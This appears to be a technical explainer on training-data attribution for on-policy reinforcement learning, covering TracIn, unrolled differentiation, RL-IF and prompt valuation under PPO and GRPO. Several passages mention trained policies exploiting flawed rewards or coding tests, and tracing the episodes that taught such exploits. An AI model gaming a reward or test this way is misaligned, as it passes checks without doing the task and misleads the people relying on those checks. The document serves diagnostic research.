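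Pruthi and colleagues also offer a version that needs only a few saved checkpoints. It multiplies the example's gradient by the target's gradient at each checkpoint and assumes that training used the example once between checkpoints. On-policy training violates that assumption. For a round-3 episode and a checkpoint from round 50, the product estimates the effect of training on that episode at round 50, which never happened.

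### What to measure, and on which data

Hu and colleagues use two target functions. The simpler one is the log-probability of a chosen action $a$ in a chosen state $s$:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

This function suits questions about a particular behavior, such as why a simulated car began to slow down behind other vehicles. It can be used for the whole run, so scores from different rounds measure influence on the same quantity.

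The other target stands in for expected return. Using the return $J(\theta)$ directly would be difficult, because each policy generates different episodes, which leaves no fixed validation set, and because the returns of individual episodes are very noisy. Hu and colleagues instead take states and actions from a fixed reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ and weight their log-probabilities by estimated advantages:

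$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big]$$

In round $k$, the reference policy is $\pi_{\theta_k}$, which generated the batch. At the start of the round, the gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$ is the policy gradient, so if the advantages are accurate, a small step that raises $f^{\text{return}}$ also raises the true expected return. This becomes less reliable as the parameters move away from $\theta_k$. Because the reference policy changes every round, scores for $f^{\text{return}}$ from different rounds measure changes in different functions, and their sum is not the change in any one of them.

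This choice also lets the training batch serve as its own validation set. The batch is already a sample from $\pi_{\theta_k}$, so estimating $f^{\text{return}}$ requires no extra episodes. At the start of the round, the estimated gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$ is the average of the records' policy gradients, $\bar g$, and each record's score is proportional to $g_i^{\top}\bar g$. This looks circular because $\bar g$ is computed from the records being scored, possibly with the same bad advantages, but a record still gets a negative score when its gradient points against the batch average.

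Hu and colleagues argue that the average is fairly reliable even when many individual records are not. Suppose each of ten records pushes a parameter up or down by 1, and the parameter should rise. If eight push up and two push down, the average is +0.6, and the two mistaken records get negative scores. But if six push down, the average is −0.2, and the four correct records get negative scores instead. The method therefore depends on the batch average pointing in the right direction, which PPO also needs to improve.

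A flaw in the reward is harder to detect this way. Successful exploits get positive advantages, so they count as progress under $f^{\text{return}}$. An investigator looking for the episodes that reinforced an exploit would do better with $f^{\text{action}}$, or with validation data that doesn't depend on the flawed reward.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) uses outside validation data for language models that solve reasoning problems. The target is the average log-probability of solutions that people preferred, and the method scores each whole response by how well its PPO gradient aligns with the gradient of that target. This avoids the circularity, but the scores depend on the quality and style of the preferred solutions.

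### Harmful records and wrong advantages

In supervised learning, a common test of an attribution method is whether it finds mislabeled examples. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10 percent of the labels in an image dataset and ranked each example by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, while the first fifth of each of the two rival rankings contained less than half. In PPO, a bad advantage estimate is the counterpart of a wrong label.

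Hu and colleagues looked for such errors in FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with holes and gets a reward only for reaching the goal. They scored the records against $f^{\text{return}}$ and examined those with the most negative scores. In rounds 2, 5 and 10, some of these were moves away from the goal that had positive advantages, and others were moves toward it that had negative advantages. In MiniGrid, another navigation task, the most harmful records included moves away from the goal that had positive advantages.

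To check this impression in FrozenLake, they computed a more reliable advantage $\bar A$ by averaging the returns of many sampled episodes (Monte Carlo estimation). The comparison revealed the sign errors mentioned earlier and showed that $\hat A$ and $\bar A$ were often far apart for the most harmful records. The product $\bar A \cdot \hat A$ is positive when the signs agree and very negative when a large estimate has the wrong sign. It fell strongly from the most helpful records to the most harmful.

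This is good evidence that errors in a batch can be found using the batch itself, because the Monte Carlo estimates play no part in the scores. Hu and colleagues also tried discarding records whose $\bar A$ and $\hat A$ had opposite signs. In FrozenLake, this improved training about as much as discarding records by influence. In MiniGrid, it failed to improve on standard PPO and sometimes made training worse. They had estimated $\bar A$ from repeated visits within the batch, which are rare in MiniGrid's larger state space, so the estimates may have been too noisy. They also raise the possibility that influence scores detect kinds of harm that don't show up as advantage errors. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

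For language models, Shu and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for faulty reasoning in responses that reached the correct answer to a math problem. Its labels matched human judgment on 93 of 100 responses checked by hand. With Rho-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, 9 percent of the correct answers with negative scores relied on logically flawed steps, compared with 4 percent of those with positive scores. Another 30 percent of the negative group skipped essential steps, compared with 19 percent of the positive group.

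The scores therefore contain some information about reasoning that the final answer doesn't. But well over half of the correct answers with negative scores had none of the faults that Shu and colleagues looked for. The difference in skipped steps may also reflect style, because a terse solution is likely to align poorly with human solutions that spell everything out.

### Removing the records and repeating the round

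Hu and colleagues tested the scores more directly by removing records. In each round, they discarded every record with a negative score for $f^{\text{return}}$, went back to $\theta_k$, and repeated the update on the remaining records. They then compared the new policy's average return in test episodes with that of the policy trained on the full batch. They tested each round separately, so the gains from one round's removal did not carry over to the next, and they used three random seeds.

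Removal usually raised the return. In four environments, discarding a similar number of records at random usually lowered it. This control is needed because a smaller batch also means fewer gradient steps, which alone could have changed the result. The test measures the return in new episodes, so it doesn't require $f^{\text{return}}$ to be accurate.

The clearest failure came in round 9 of Highway, the simulated driving task. Standard PPO got worse in that round, and removing the records scored as harmful made the result worse still. Hu and colleagues conclude that the scores can become unreliable when PPO itself fails to improve. One would expect this if the average pull of the batch was wrong, and this unreliability limits the method's use for diagnosing a collapse in training.

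The test supports the sign of the scores for large groups of records. It doesn't show whether the scores rank individual records correctly or have the right size. It also stops at the end of the round, so it can't show whether a removed record would have helped later. The framework is the basis of IIF, a filtering algorithm that discards some of the lowest-scoring records in every round.

### What changes under GRPO

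GRPO also finishes generating its batch before the update, but the responses in a group share a baseline. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, gives the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula as the square root of the average squared deviation. With that convention, a group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 has these advantages before and after a deletion:

| Group | Correct response | Each wrong response |
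|---|---|---|
| All four responses | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Correct response deleted | – | 0 |
| One wrong response deleted | 1.41 | −0.71 |

Deleting the correct response leaves no learning signal. The standard deviation of the rewards is then also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in *OR Else* (2026). Deleting a wrong response lowers the correct response's advantage and makes the advantages of the remaining wrong responses more negative.

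TracIn keeps the advantages at the values that training actually used. Let $u_i$ be the product of the target's gradient and the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability. Apart from a common factor, and ignoring differences in length, the group changes the target by

$$1.73\,u_1 - 0.58\,(u_2 + u_3 + u_4)$$

Each response still gets its own term, and the terms add up to the group's total, but they no longer match the effect of deleting a response. TracIn credits the correct response with $1.73\,u_1$, while deleting that response and recomputing the advantages removes the entire sum. Suppose the target is the log-probability of the fourth response, which is wrong, and the other responses' gradients don't affect it. TracIn then attributes the fall in that probability entirely to the fourth response and gives the correct response a score of zero, even though the probability would not have fallen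 without the correct response.

The fourth response's own term is $-0.58\,u_4$. If the update still divides by four after the deletion, removing that response takes away

$$-0.58\,u_4 + 0.32\,u_1 + 0.13\,(u_2 + u_3)$$

The extra terms appear because the failed response raised the other responses' advantages. Dividing by three instead of four changes the result again. The push on the correct response is then 1.41/3 = 0.47, compared with 1.73/4 = 0.43 in the full group. The choice of divisor after the deletion therefore determines whether the failed response is found to have strengthened or weakened the push toward the correct one.

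Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't solve the problem, because the mean reward also depends on the whole group. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) measures the signal strength of plain mean-centered advantages by their variance, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of correct responses. The variance is 0.19 for the full group, 0.22 after deleting a wrong response, and zero after deleting the correct one.

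Shu and colleagues chose PPO over GRPO because of this dependence. They acknowledge that PPO implementations also link records, for example by normalizing advantages across a batch, but they treat the advantages as fixed. One response affects the average of a large batch much less than that of a group of four. Hu and colleagues expect their framework to extend to GRPO as long as each item has a well-defined gradient. A response meets this condition if the advantages are held fixed, but its score then describes the effect of slightly reducing the response's weight, not of deleting it. One can also treat the whole group as one item, since deleting it does not change the advantages in other groups.

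### Optimizers and the missing counterfactual

The derivation of TracIn assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which a record moves the parameters along its own gradient and only during the steps that use it. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step according to the size of recent gradients and carry momentum from one step to the next. A record can therefore move the parameters in a different direction from its gradient and continue to affect them after the step that used it. If the optimizer keeps its momentum between rounds, some of this effect reaches the next round, where the local score doesn't count it.

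Hu and colleagues computed scores as if the optimizer were SGD, and they list this as a limitation. The assumption doesn't hold for BipedalWalker or the language model, which they trained with Adam. They used SGD in the other five control environments, including FrozenLake, so the limitation doesn't affect the advantage diagnosis there.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much such a mismatch can matter in supervised training by comparing influence estimates with actual retraining for models trained with AdamW. Modeling AdamW instead of assuming SGD raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate tested, from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and from 0.72 to 0.79 for a small digit classifier. Unlike TracIn, these estimates follow an example's effect through later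 steps, so the figures don't apply directly to the local scores, but they suggest that assuming SGD is riskier for language models than for small networks.

The other limitation is that the score has no clear counterfactual meaning. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to TracIn and mainly to the difficulty of tracing causes when the policy and its data keep changing each other. For a round with one small gradient step and fixed advantages, the score approximates the effect of removing a record's contribution. With hundreds of steps, it leaves out how the removal would have changed the other records' contributions, and it never includes effects on later rounds. Liu and colleagues call the local view myopic for that reason.

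## The case for following an episode through later updates and rollouts

A local score measures an episode's effect only through the end of the round, but that effect can change sign later. Liu and colleagues removed individual records from PPO runs on LunarLander, where an agent learns to land a spacecraft, and measured the effect after different numbers of further rounds. Some records that steadied the lander looked harmful at first but proved beneficial in the long run, while others showed the reverse pattern. Local scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

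*Unrolled differentiation* treats the training run as one long calculation, from the weight of each record to the final policy, and differentiates the target function through every update in between. It estimates a leave-one-out effect, which TracIn doesn't. In the bandit, the first episode's TracIn score doesn't depend on the round 2 draw. With that draw held fixed, unrolled differentiation predicts a drop of 0.079 for A and 0.118 for B, close to the true drops of 0.084 and 0.122.

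### Unrolling on a fixed dataset

The supervised version is called SGD-influence. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) compares two training runs that start from the same parameters and use the same minibatches in the same order, except that one run skips example $z$.

Suppose training uses $z$ once, at step $s$, in a minibatch of $b$ examples with learning rate $\eta_s$. The normal run's update includes the term $-\frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)$, and a second run omits it. Right after the step, the second run's parameters minus the normal run's are therefore $\Delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)$.

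From then on both runs use identical data, but they compute their gradients at slightly different parameters. To first order, the gradients differ by $H_t\Delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the minibatch loss at step $t$. Each later step therefore changes the gap by

$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx \Delta_t - \eta_t H_t \Delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_t$$

and the gap at the end of training is a product of such factors applied to the initial one:

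$$\Delta_T \approx (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\;\frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)$$

Multiplying $\Delta_T$ by the target's gradient at the final parameters gives the estimated effect on the target.

The factors describe how later training shrinks or enlarges the gap the example caused. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining gap in a direction where the curvature is 1, leaving only 12 percent after 20 steps. In a flat direction, the gap doesn't change. Where the loss curves downward with a curvature of −1, the gap grows by a tenth per step and is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps.

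These factors also explain where the inverse Hessian in the classical formula comes from. Suppose the earlier model, which averages ten numbers including 14, has settled at the average of 5 under gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Every step uses the number 14 and leaves a gap of 0.1 × (−9)/10 = −0.09, which each later step multiplies by 0.9. What remains of these gaps adds up to −0.09 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.9, the same answer as the classical formula. If training stops early, the sum has fewer terms. SGD-influence therefore doesn't need the parameters to be at a minimum or the Hessian to have an inverse, and PPO violates both conditions.

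Computing the product separately for every example would be slow, so Hara and colleagues work backward from the end of training, starting with the target's gradient there, $u$. At each step, they score every example in the minibatch by the product of $u$ with the example's gradient, times $\eta_t/b$, and then replace $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$. One sweep scores the whole dataset. The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, but the sweep needs only the vector $H_t u$, the derivative of the number $u^\top\nabla\ell$ with respect to the parameters. Computing this *Hessian-vector product* takes time proportional to that of an ordinary gradient calculation.

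To test the scores, Hara and colleagues trained small models on 200 examples, then retrained them with each example left out in turn. They compared the estimated and true rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. For logistic regression, SGD-influence reached between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for the classical formula. For a small neural network, it reached 0.75 on one dataset and 0.45 on the other two, compared with 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for the classical formula. Following the training steps helped in every case, but the neural-network rankings were still far from exact.

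### Differentiating exactly, for one target or many

For plain SGD, the product of factors is the exact derivative of the final parameters with respect to the example's weight. The estimated effect of removing the example completely is approximate only because it extrapolates from a small change in that weight. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC computes this kind of derivative for other optimizers and much larger models.

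MAGIC includes the optimizer's variables in the training state. With Adam, the state includes the parameters and the two running averages that Adam keeps of recent gradients and their squares. MAGIC applies the chain rule backward through the whole update from one state to the next, so the derivative includes momentum and rescaling, which TracIn ignores.

The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order, and storing all of them would take too much memory for a large model. MAGIC stores a number of states that grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, $T$, and recomputes the rest from those. In theory, this takes about as much work as $T + T\log T$ training steps. Ilyas and Engstrom report that in practice it takes three to five times as long as training the model once.

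The predictions were very accurate in tests that removed random subsets containing 1 percent of the training data and retrained the model with all other randomness fixed. The LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached about 0.25. It was 0.97 for the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B, where existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions also had roughly the right size. Accuracy fell when the subsets were larger, up to 20 percent of the data, because a linear extrapolation gets worse with distance.

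These results are the best evidence for unrolled differentiation, but they depend on training responding smoothly to the data weights, and in many standard setups it doesn't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this simply by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, although nothing can then be attributed to the data in those steps. That loss would matter little when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

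MAGIC's other drawback is that each target function needs its own backward pass through training, so explaining 500 outputs takes 500 passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by combining targets. A pass that starts from one target's gradient returns the influence of every training example on that target. Because differentiation is linear, a pass that starts from a weighted sum of several targets' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. Chen and colleagues run a limited number of these combined passes, then approximate each target's scores with a mixture of the results. Finding the right mixture takes an additional forward pass through training for each combined pass.

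They offer two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE keeps the total numerical error small, which favors the targets with the largest scores. SPELL gives every target similar importance, which suits the LDS better because the LDS ignores the size of the scores. The LDS figures below are for 500 targets, after removing 1 percent of the data:

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 classifier | 92-million-parameter language model |
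|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a tenth of the passes gives well under half of the full method's LDS. This may be enough to search many behaviors for ones worth a closer look. An investigator tracing a single trait has only one target function, so they can feasibly run the full pass.

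### Letting the later data change

Applying these methods to the recorded batches of an on-policy run would estimate the result of fixed-rollout replay, which leaves out the sampling effect. Liu and colleagues' RL-IF extends the derivation by adding a term for the changed probabilities of later data.

Let $\theta_t^{(j)}$ be the parameters after gradient step $j$ of round $t$, where each round has $M$ steps and starts at $\theta_t^{(0)}$. Training minimizes a loss $\ell$, the negative of the PPO objective. Suppose we reduce the weight of one use of record $z^*$, in step $l$ of round $k$, by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Let $\Delta_t^{(j)}$ be the derivative of $\theta_t^{(j)}$ with respect to $\varepsilon$.

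**The initial perturbation** is the same as in SGD-influence. The record's contribution to its own step disappears at a rate of

$$\Delta_k^{(l)} = \frac{\eta_k}{b}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_k^{(l-1)}, z^*)$$

For the rest of round $k$, the batch already exists, so the perturbation passes only through the curvature factors.

**From round $k+1$ onward**, each update depends on the parameters in two ways. It computes gradients at the current parameters, $\vartheta$, and it uses records sampled by the policy at the start of the round, whose parameters are $\beta$. The average update is

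$$F(\vartheta,\beta) = \vartheta - \eta_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t(\cdot\mid\beta)}\big[\nabla\ell(\vartheta,x)\big]$$

where $P_t(x\mid\beta)$ is the probability that the policy generates record $x$. By the chain rule, the new perturbation is the derivative with respect to $\vartheta$ times the perturbation just before the step, plus the derivative with respect to $\beta$ times the perturbation at the start of the round:

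$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = \mathbf{A}\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)} + \mathbf{B}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}$$

**The optimization matrix** $\mathbf{A} = I - \eta_t H$ is the familiar curvature factor, with $H$ the average Hessian over the minibatch.

**The sampling matrix** $\mathbf{B}$ requires the derivative of an average whose probabilities depend on $\beta$. This is the same problem as in the derivation of the policy gradient, and the same identity, $\nabla P = P\,\nabla\log P$, solves it. For any function $g$ of a record,

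$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta}\sum_x P_t(x\mid\beta)\,g(x) = \sum_x P_t(x\mid\beta)\;g(x)\,\big(\nabla\log P_t(x\mid\beta)\big)^\top$$

The right-hand side is again an average over records. Taking $g$ to be the loss gradient and estimating that average from the recorded minibatch gives

$$\mathbf{B} = -\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_x \nabla\ell(\theta_t^{(j-1)},x)\,\nabla\log P_t(x\mid\theta_t^{(0)})^\top$$

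The product $\nabla\log P_t(x)^\top\Delta_t^{(0)}$ is the relative change in the probability of record $x$. If removing $z^*$ makes a later record 10 percent less likely, the sampling term subtracts 10 percent of that record's contribution to the update. We can therefore use the recorded batch to estimate what a slightly different policy would have learned from its own data, without generating new episodes.

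Liu and colleagues want to know how removing a record affects the policy at the end of training, so they base their target on the final policy. They collect a batch of episodes from that policy and use the negative of $f^{\text{return}}$ as the target, so removing a record with a negative score should help. They prove that, when the advantages are exact and the parameters change only slightly, the leave-one-out effect on this target is approximately the expected return lost by removing the record. For tracing a trait, the probability of a particular action would work equally well as the target.

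### The two terms in the bandit

After the first episode, the bandit's policy has $\theta = 0.5$, which gives action A a probability of 0.622. Round 2 has a single gradient step, so the optimization and sampling terms both multiply the same perturbation, and their factors can be added.

If round 2 draws action A, the loss is $-\log p$. Its curvature is 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235, which makes the optimization factor 0.765. The gradient of $\log p$ is 0.378, so the sampling factor is 0.378² = 0.143. If round 2 draws action B, the reward is zero and $\theta$ does not change, so the optimization factor is 1 and the sampling factor is 0.

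| Round 2's draw | Probability | Optimization factor | Sampling factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.622 | 0.765 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| B | 0.378 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.854 | 0.089 | 0.942 |

The optimization factor is below 1 because the changed policy partly catches up, as it did in fixed-rollout replay. The sampling factor offsets some of this because the changed policy also samples A less often.

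Removing the first episode lowers $\theta$ by 0.5 at the end of round 1. With the total factor, the predicted average drop at the end of round 2 is 0.471, and the true average drop is 0.485. Without the sampling factor, the prediction would be 0.427.

An actual run supplies only one row of the table. A real minibatch averages over many records, but $\mathbf{B}$ is still a noisy estimate from one sample of what the policy might have done. It is meant to estimate the effect averaged over random numbers, not the effect in one run with shared random numbers.

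RL-IF's treatment of the sampling effect is also approximate. The exact formula from Rege weights every possible later batch by the final value of the target it leads to, while RL-IF calculates how the *average update* changes and carries that average forward. The results agree if everything after the batch is linear in the parameters. With the final $p$ as the target, the sampling effect adds 0.0099 to the exact first-order drop and 0.0092 to RL-IF's average estimate. The gap could be much wider if a few lucky draws made training go very differently, as when a policy discovers an exploit.

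### Scoring every record in one sweep

As with SGD-influence, a backward pass avoids following each record separately. It starts with $u$, the target's gradient at the final parameters, and an empty vector $v$. For each gradient step, from the last to the first, it does the following:

1. Score every record in the minibatch by $s(x) = \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,u^\top\nabla\ell(x)$.
2. Subtract $s(x)\,\nabla\log P_t(x)$ from $v$ for every record.
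3. Replace $u$ with $u - \eta_t H u$.

When it reaches the start of the round, it adds $v$ to $u$ and empties $v$. It waits until then because a record can't influence the sampling of its own batch.

The score $s(x)$ is the estimated effect of removing record $x$, so it is negative for a record that raised the target. For such a record, step 2 adds to $v$ the direction that makes the record more likely. When the sweep reaches earlier rounds, any record that moved the parameters in that direction gets credit for it. In principle, the episode where an exploit first appeared can therefore receive credit for the later episodes that repeated it, which isn't possible with the TracIn ledger.

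The sweep needs the minibatches and the parameters before every gradient step. A checkpoint saved once per round isn't enough unless the program recomputes the steps in between. In the language-model experiment of Liu and colleagues, each round has 32 gradient steps and the scores cover two rounds, so the sweep uses 64 sets of parameters. The experiment uses LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, so each set is far smaller than the model's 2.7 billion parameters. If all of a large model's parameters were trained, the sweep would need much more storage or a recomputation scheme like MAGIC's.

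For fixed datasets, Hara and colleagues found a method that takes less computation. They used the scores to choose which training examples to discard from two image datasets, and the models improved about as much when they retraced only the last of 20 passes through the data as when they retraced all of them. But retracing only the last part of an on-policy run wouldn't help to find an early episode that started a habit, because that part doesn't contain the episode.

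On control tasks, Liu and colleagues measured the extra time when they used the scores to discard records and then repeated the updates without them. The times are in seconds per round:

| Task | Ordinary collection and training | Attribution | Repeated updates | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.1 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 112% |
| HalfCheetah | 18.0 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 107% |
| Hopper | 27.5 | 14.3 | 5.7 | 72% |
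| BipedalWalker | 34.2 | 15.6 | 5.7 | 62% |
| LunarLander | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 120% |
| FrozenLake | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 128% |

Attribution alone, which is all that diagnosing a run requires, adds between 36 and 83 percent. These times are for RL-IF-opt, the version without the sampling term. Liu and colleagues use it for filtering because it did about as well as the full version in their two-round LDS tests.

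For the language model, the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix replaced the Hessian, which it approximates without second derivatives of the network. Each training step, including the filtering, then took about 1.5 times as long as usual. This makes it practical to follow an episode for a couple of rounds, although the scores then also depend on how well the substitute matrix describes the curvature.

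### The old policy inside PPO's update

The bandit uses the plain policy gradient. In PPO, the policy that collects the data affects the update both by determining which records the batch contains and by serving as the denominator $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the ratio $\rho$. The derivation of RL-IF differentiates the sampling but treats the denominator as fixed.

This matters because the ratio exists to compensate for the sampling. If the data-collecting policy chooses an action less often, each record of that action has a smaller denominator and counts for more. Without clipping, and with a fixed advantage for each action, these changes cancel in the average update for a given state:

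$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,\hat A(s,a) = \sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)$$

The old policy drops out, so a change in how often it chooses each action has no separate effect. The curvature of the ratio already accounts for this change, and it differs from the curvature of $\log\pi_\theta$.

In the bandit, if round 2 uses PPO's ratio, the single gradient step is the same as before because $\rho$ equals 1. But differentiating with the denominator held fixed changes the average optimization factor to 0.942, which is already the correct total. Adding the sampling factor of 0.089 counts the same effect twice and gives 1.031. In this case the optimization-only version is accurate, even though the sampling effect is real. So similar scores for the two versions of RL-IF don't by themselves show that changes in later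 data are unimportant.

The KL penalty, which pulls the policy toward $\pi_{\text{old}}$, raises a related issue. In resampled retraining, the changed policy begins each round as its own $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the penalty exerts no pull at first. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is held fixed during differentiation, the penalty is treated as pulling the changed policy back toward the original one. With a penalty coefficient of 1, this would wrongly subtract 0.235 from the bandit's factor. Liu and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Ant. Differentiating $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as well would remove both errors.

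Removing an episode also changes what the value network learns, and therefore the advantages in later rounds. RL-IF treats a record's advantage as part of the record, so the changed probabilities don't capture this effect on later advantages.

### Actions without their states

The formula for $\mathbf{B}$ calls for the probability of a whole record, which is a state and an action. That probability has two parts:

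$$\log P_t(s,a\mid\theta) = \log d_\theta(s) + \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $d_\theta(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$. The policy network gives the action's probability directly, but no simple formula gives $d_\theta(s)$, because it depends on the policy's earlier actions and on how the environment responded. Liu and colleagues use only the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ and leave out $d_\theta(s)$.

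This approximation can miss much of the sampling effect. Suppose an agent enters a room in 60 percent of its episodes, and an exploit is available only there. Removing an early episode lowers that to 50 percent without changing what the agent does once inside. Records from the room should then become about 17 percent rarer. The approximation reduces the weight of the action of entering the room, but it leaves every record from inside the room at full weight because the action probabilities there haven't changed. The early episode therefore gets no credit for the exploits it made possible by making the agent more likely to enter the room.

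An investigator could recover the missing part from the episode's history. The environment's transition probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the derivative, as they do in the policy gradient, leaving the sum of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the actions in the episode. Rege uses the same fact in the exact reweighting formula, which multiplies the ratios of new to old action probabilities along an entire continuation. The sum is noisy because every action adds a random contribution. In control tasks, an episode can also begin in one round and end in the next, in which case its later states depend on two different policies.

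A language model that gives a single response to each prompt is a much easier case. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset, and the state at each token is just the prompt and the tokens written so far. No environment intervenes, so the probability of the whole response $y$ to prompt $q$ is known exactly:

$$\log P(y\mid q,\theta) = \sum_i \log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. PPO and GRPO already compute these token probabilities for their ratios. Taking the whole response as the item in $\mathbf{B}$, instead of a single token, removes the approximation.

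The difference can be large even for short responses. If a removal makes each of a response's 30 tokens 1 percent less likely in its context, the whole response becomes about 26 percent less likely. A token-by-token calculation would reduce the last token's weight by only 1 percent, even though the policy reaches that token's context only by writing the 29 tokens before it.

The probabilities must be those of the sampler that generated the text, including the effects of any temperature setting or rule that discards unlikely tokens. With GRPO, the item should be the whole group, because each response's advantage depends on the others. The group's log-probability is the sum of its responses' log-probabilities. If the training system picks prompts according to the model's current performance, the calculation must also include influence through the choice of prompts. Correcting for the sampled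 text doesn't fix the double counting with PPO's ratio. Fixing that requires differentiating $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as well.

Liu and colleagues haven't tested this approach on language models. Their toxicity experiment would suit it well, because it generates 30-token responses without adjusting the temperature or discarding unlikely tokens, but they computed its scores with the optimization-only version.

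## The case for valuing prompts instead of episodes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model trains on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes new responses in every round, but the prompts come from a list that engineers put together before training. That list resembles a supervised dataset, so we can clearly define the effect of removing one prompt as the difference between a model trained on the full list and one trained on the list without that prompt.

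Let $Q$ be the list, $q$ one of its prompts and $f(\theta_T)$ the target function at the end of training. The value of having $q$ on the list is

$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta_T)\mid Q\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta_T)\mid Q\setminus q\big]$$

where both averages are over the random numbers used in training. Both runs start from the same pretrained model and write their own responses, so nobody has to decide what to do with recorded episodes. In GRPO, removing a prompt removes its whole group of responses, so no advantages have to be recomputed. The definition also matches a decision that engineers actually face, because a new run can use the same prompt again, though not the same episode.

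Valuing prompts instead of episodes loses detail. If one of eight responses to a coding problem exploited a flaw in its tests, the prompt's score combines that response with seven legitimate attempts. The score might help find problems that are prone to exploits, but it can't identify the response from which the model learned one.

$V(q)$ also includes every effect that removing $q$ has on later responses to other prompts. Measuring it takes many complete training runs, and the methods below estimate a much narrower quantity.

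### The gradient of a prompt

When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected return on a prompt is its solve rate $p(q)$, the probability that the model answers correctly. Zhu and colleagues apply TracIn's first-order reasoning to prompts. They measure the influence of a training prompt $q$ on a test prompt $q'$ by the inner product of the two policy gradients, $\nabla p(q)^\top \nabla p(q')$. This inner product times the learning rate is roughly how much one step of training on $q$ raises the solve rate on $q'$.

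The product depends on how much the model still has to learn from $q$ and on whether the two gradients point in similar directions. If the solve rate is $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta)$, its gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.02 for one it solves 98 percent of the time. *Behavior Injection* (2025) identifies the same two conditions for effective training: solve rates that leave a learning signal, and training prompts whose updates help on other prompts.

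CROPI, the selection method of Zhu and colleagues, uses only the gradient's direction. It divides each gradient by its length, so the score is a cosine similarity. This prevents response length and solve rate from dominating the ranking, but the score no longer estimates the size of an effect. A prompt the model almost always solves gets the same score as one it solves half the time if their gradients point in the same direction, although training on the second would change the model more.

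### Reusing the starting model's responses

Estimating a prompt's gradient normally requires fresh responses from the current policy, and generating them takes about nine times as long as the gradient computation. CROPI avoids this cost by having the starting model, $\pi_0$, write $K$ responses to every prompt before training. At later checkpoints it estimates each prompt's gradient from those old responses:

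$$\hat g(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_t \hat A_k\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid q,y_{k,<t})}{\pi_0(y_{k,t}\mid q,y_{k,<t})}$$

Here $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of response $k$, $|y_k|$ is the response's length, and $\hat A_k$ is its GRPO advantage among the old responses.

An exact correction would weight each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If the current policy makes each token of a 500-token response 1 percent more likely, that ratio is about 145, and a few such responses would dominate the estimate. CROPI uses a separate ratio for each token, which keeps the weights moderate but ignores how much more or less often the current policy would reach that point in the response. RL-IF's approximation of the sampling effect ignores this too.

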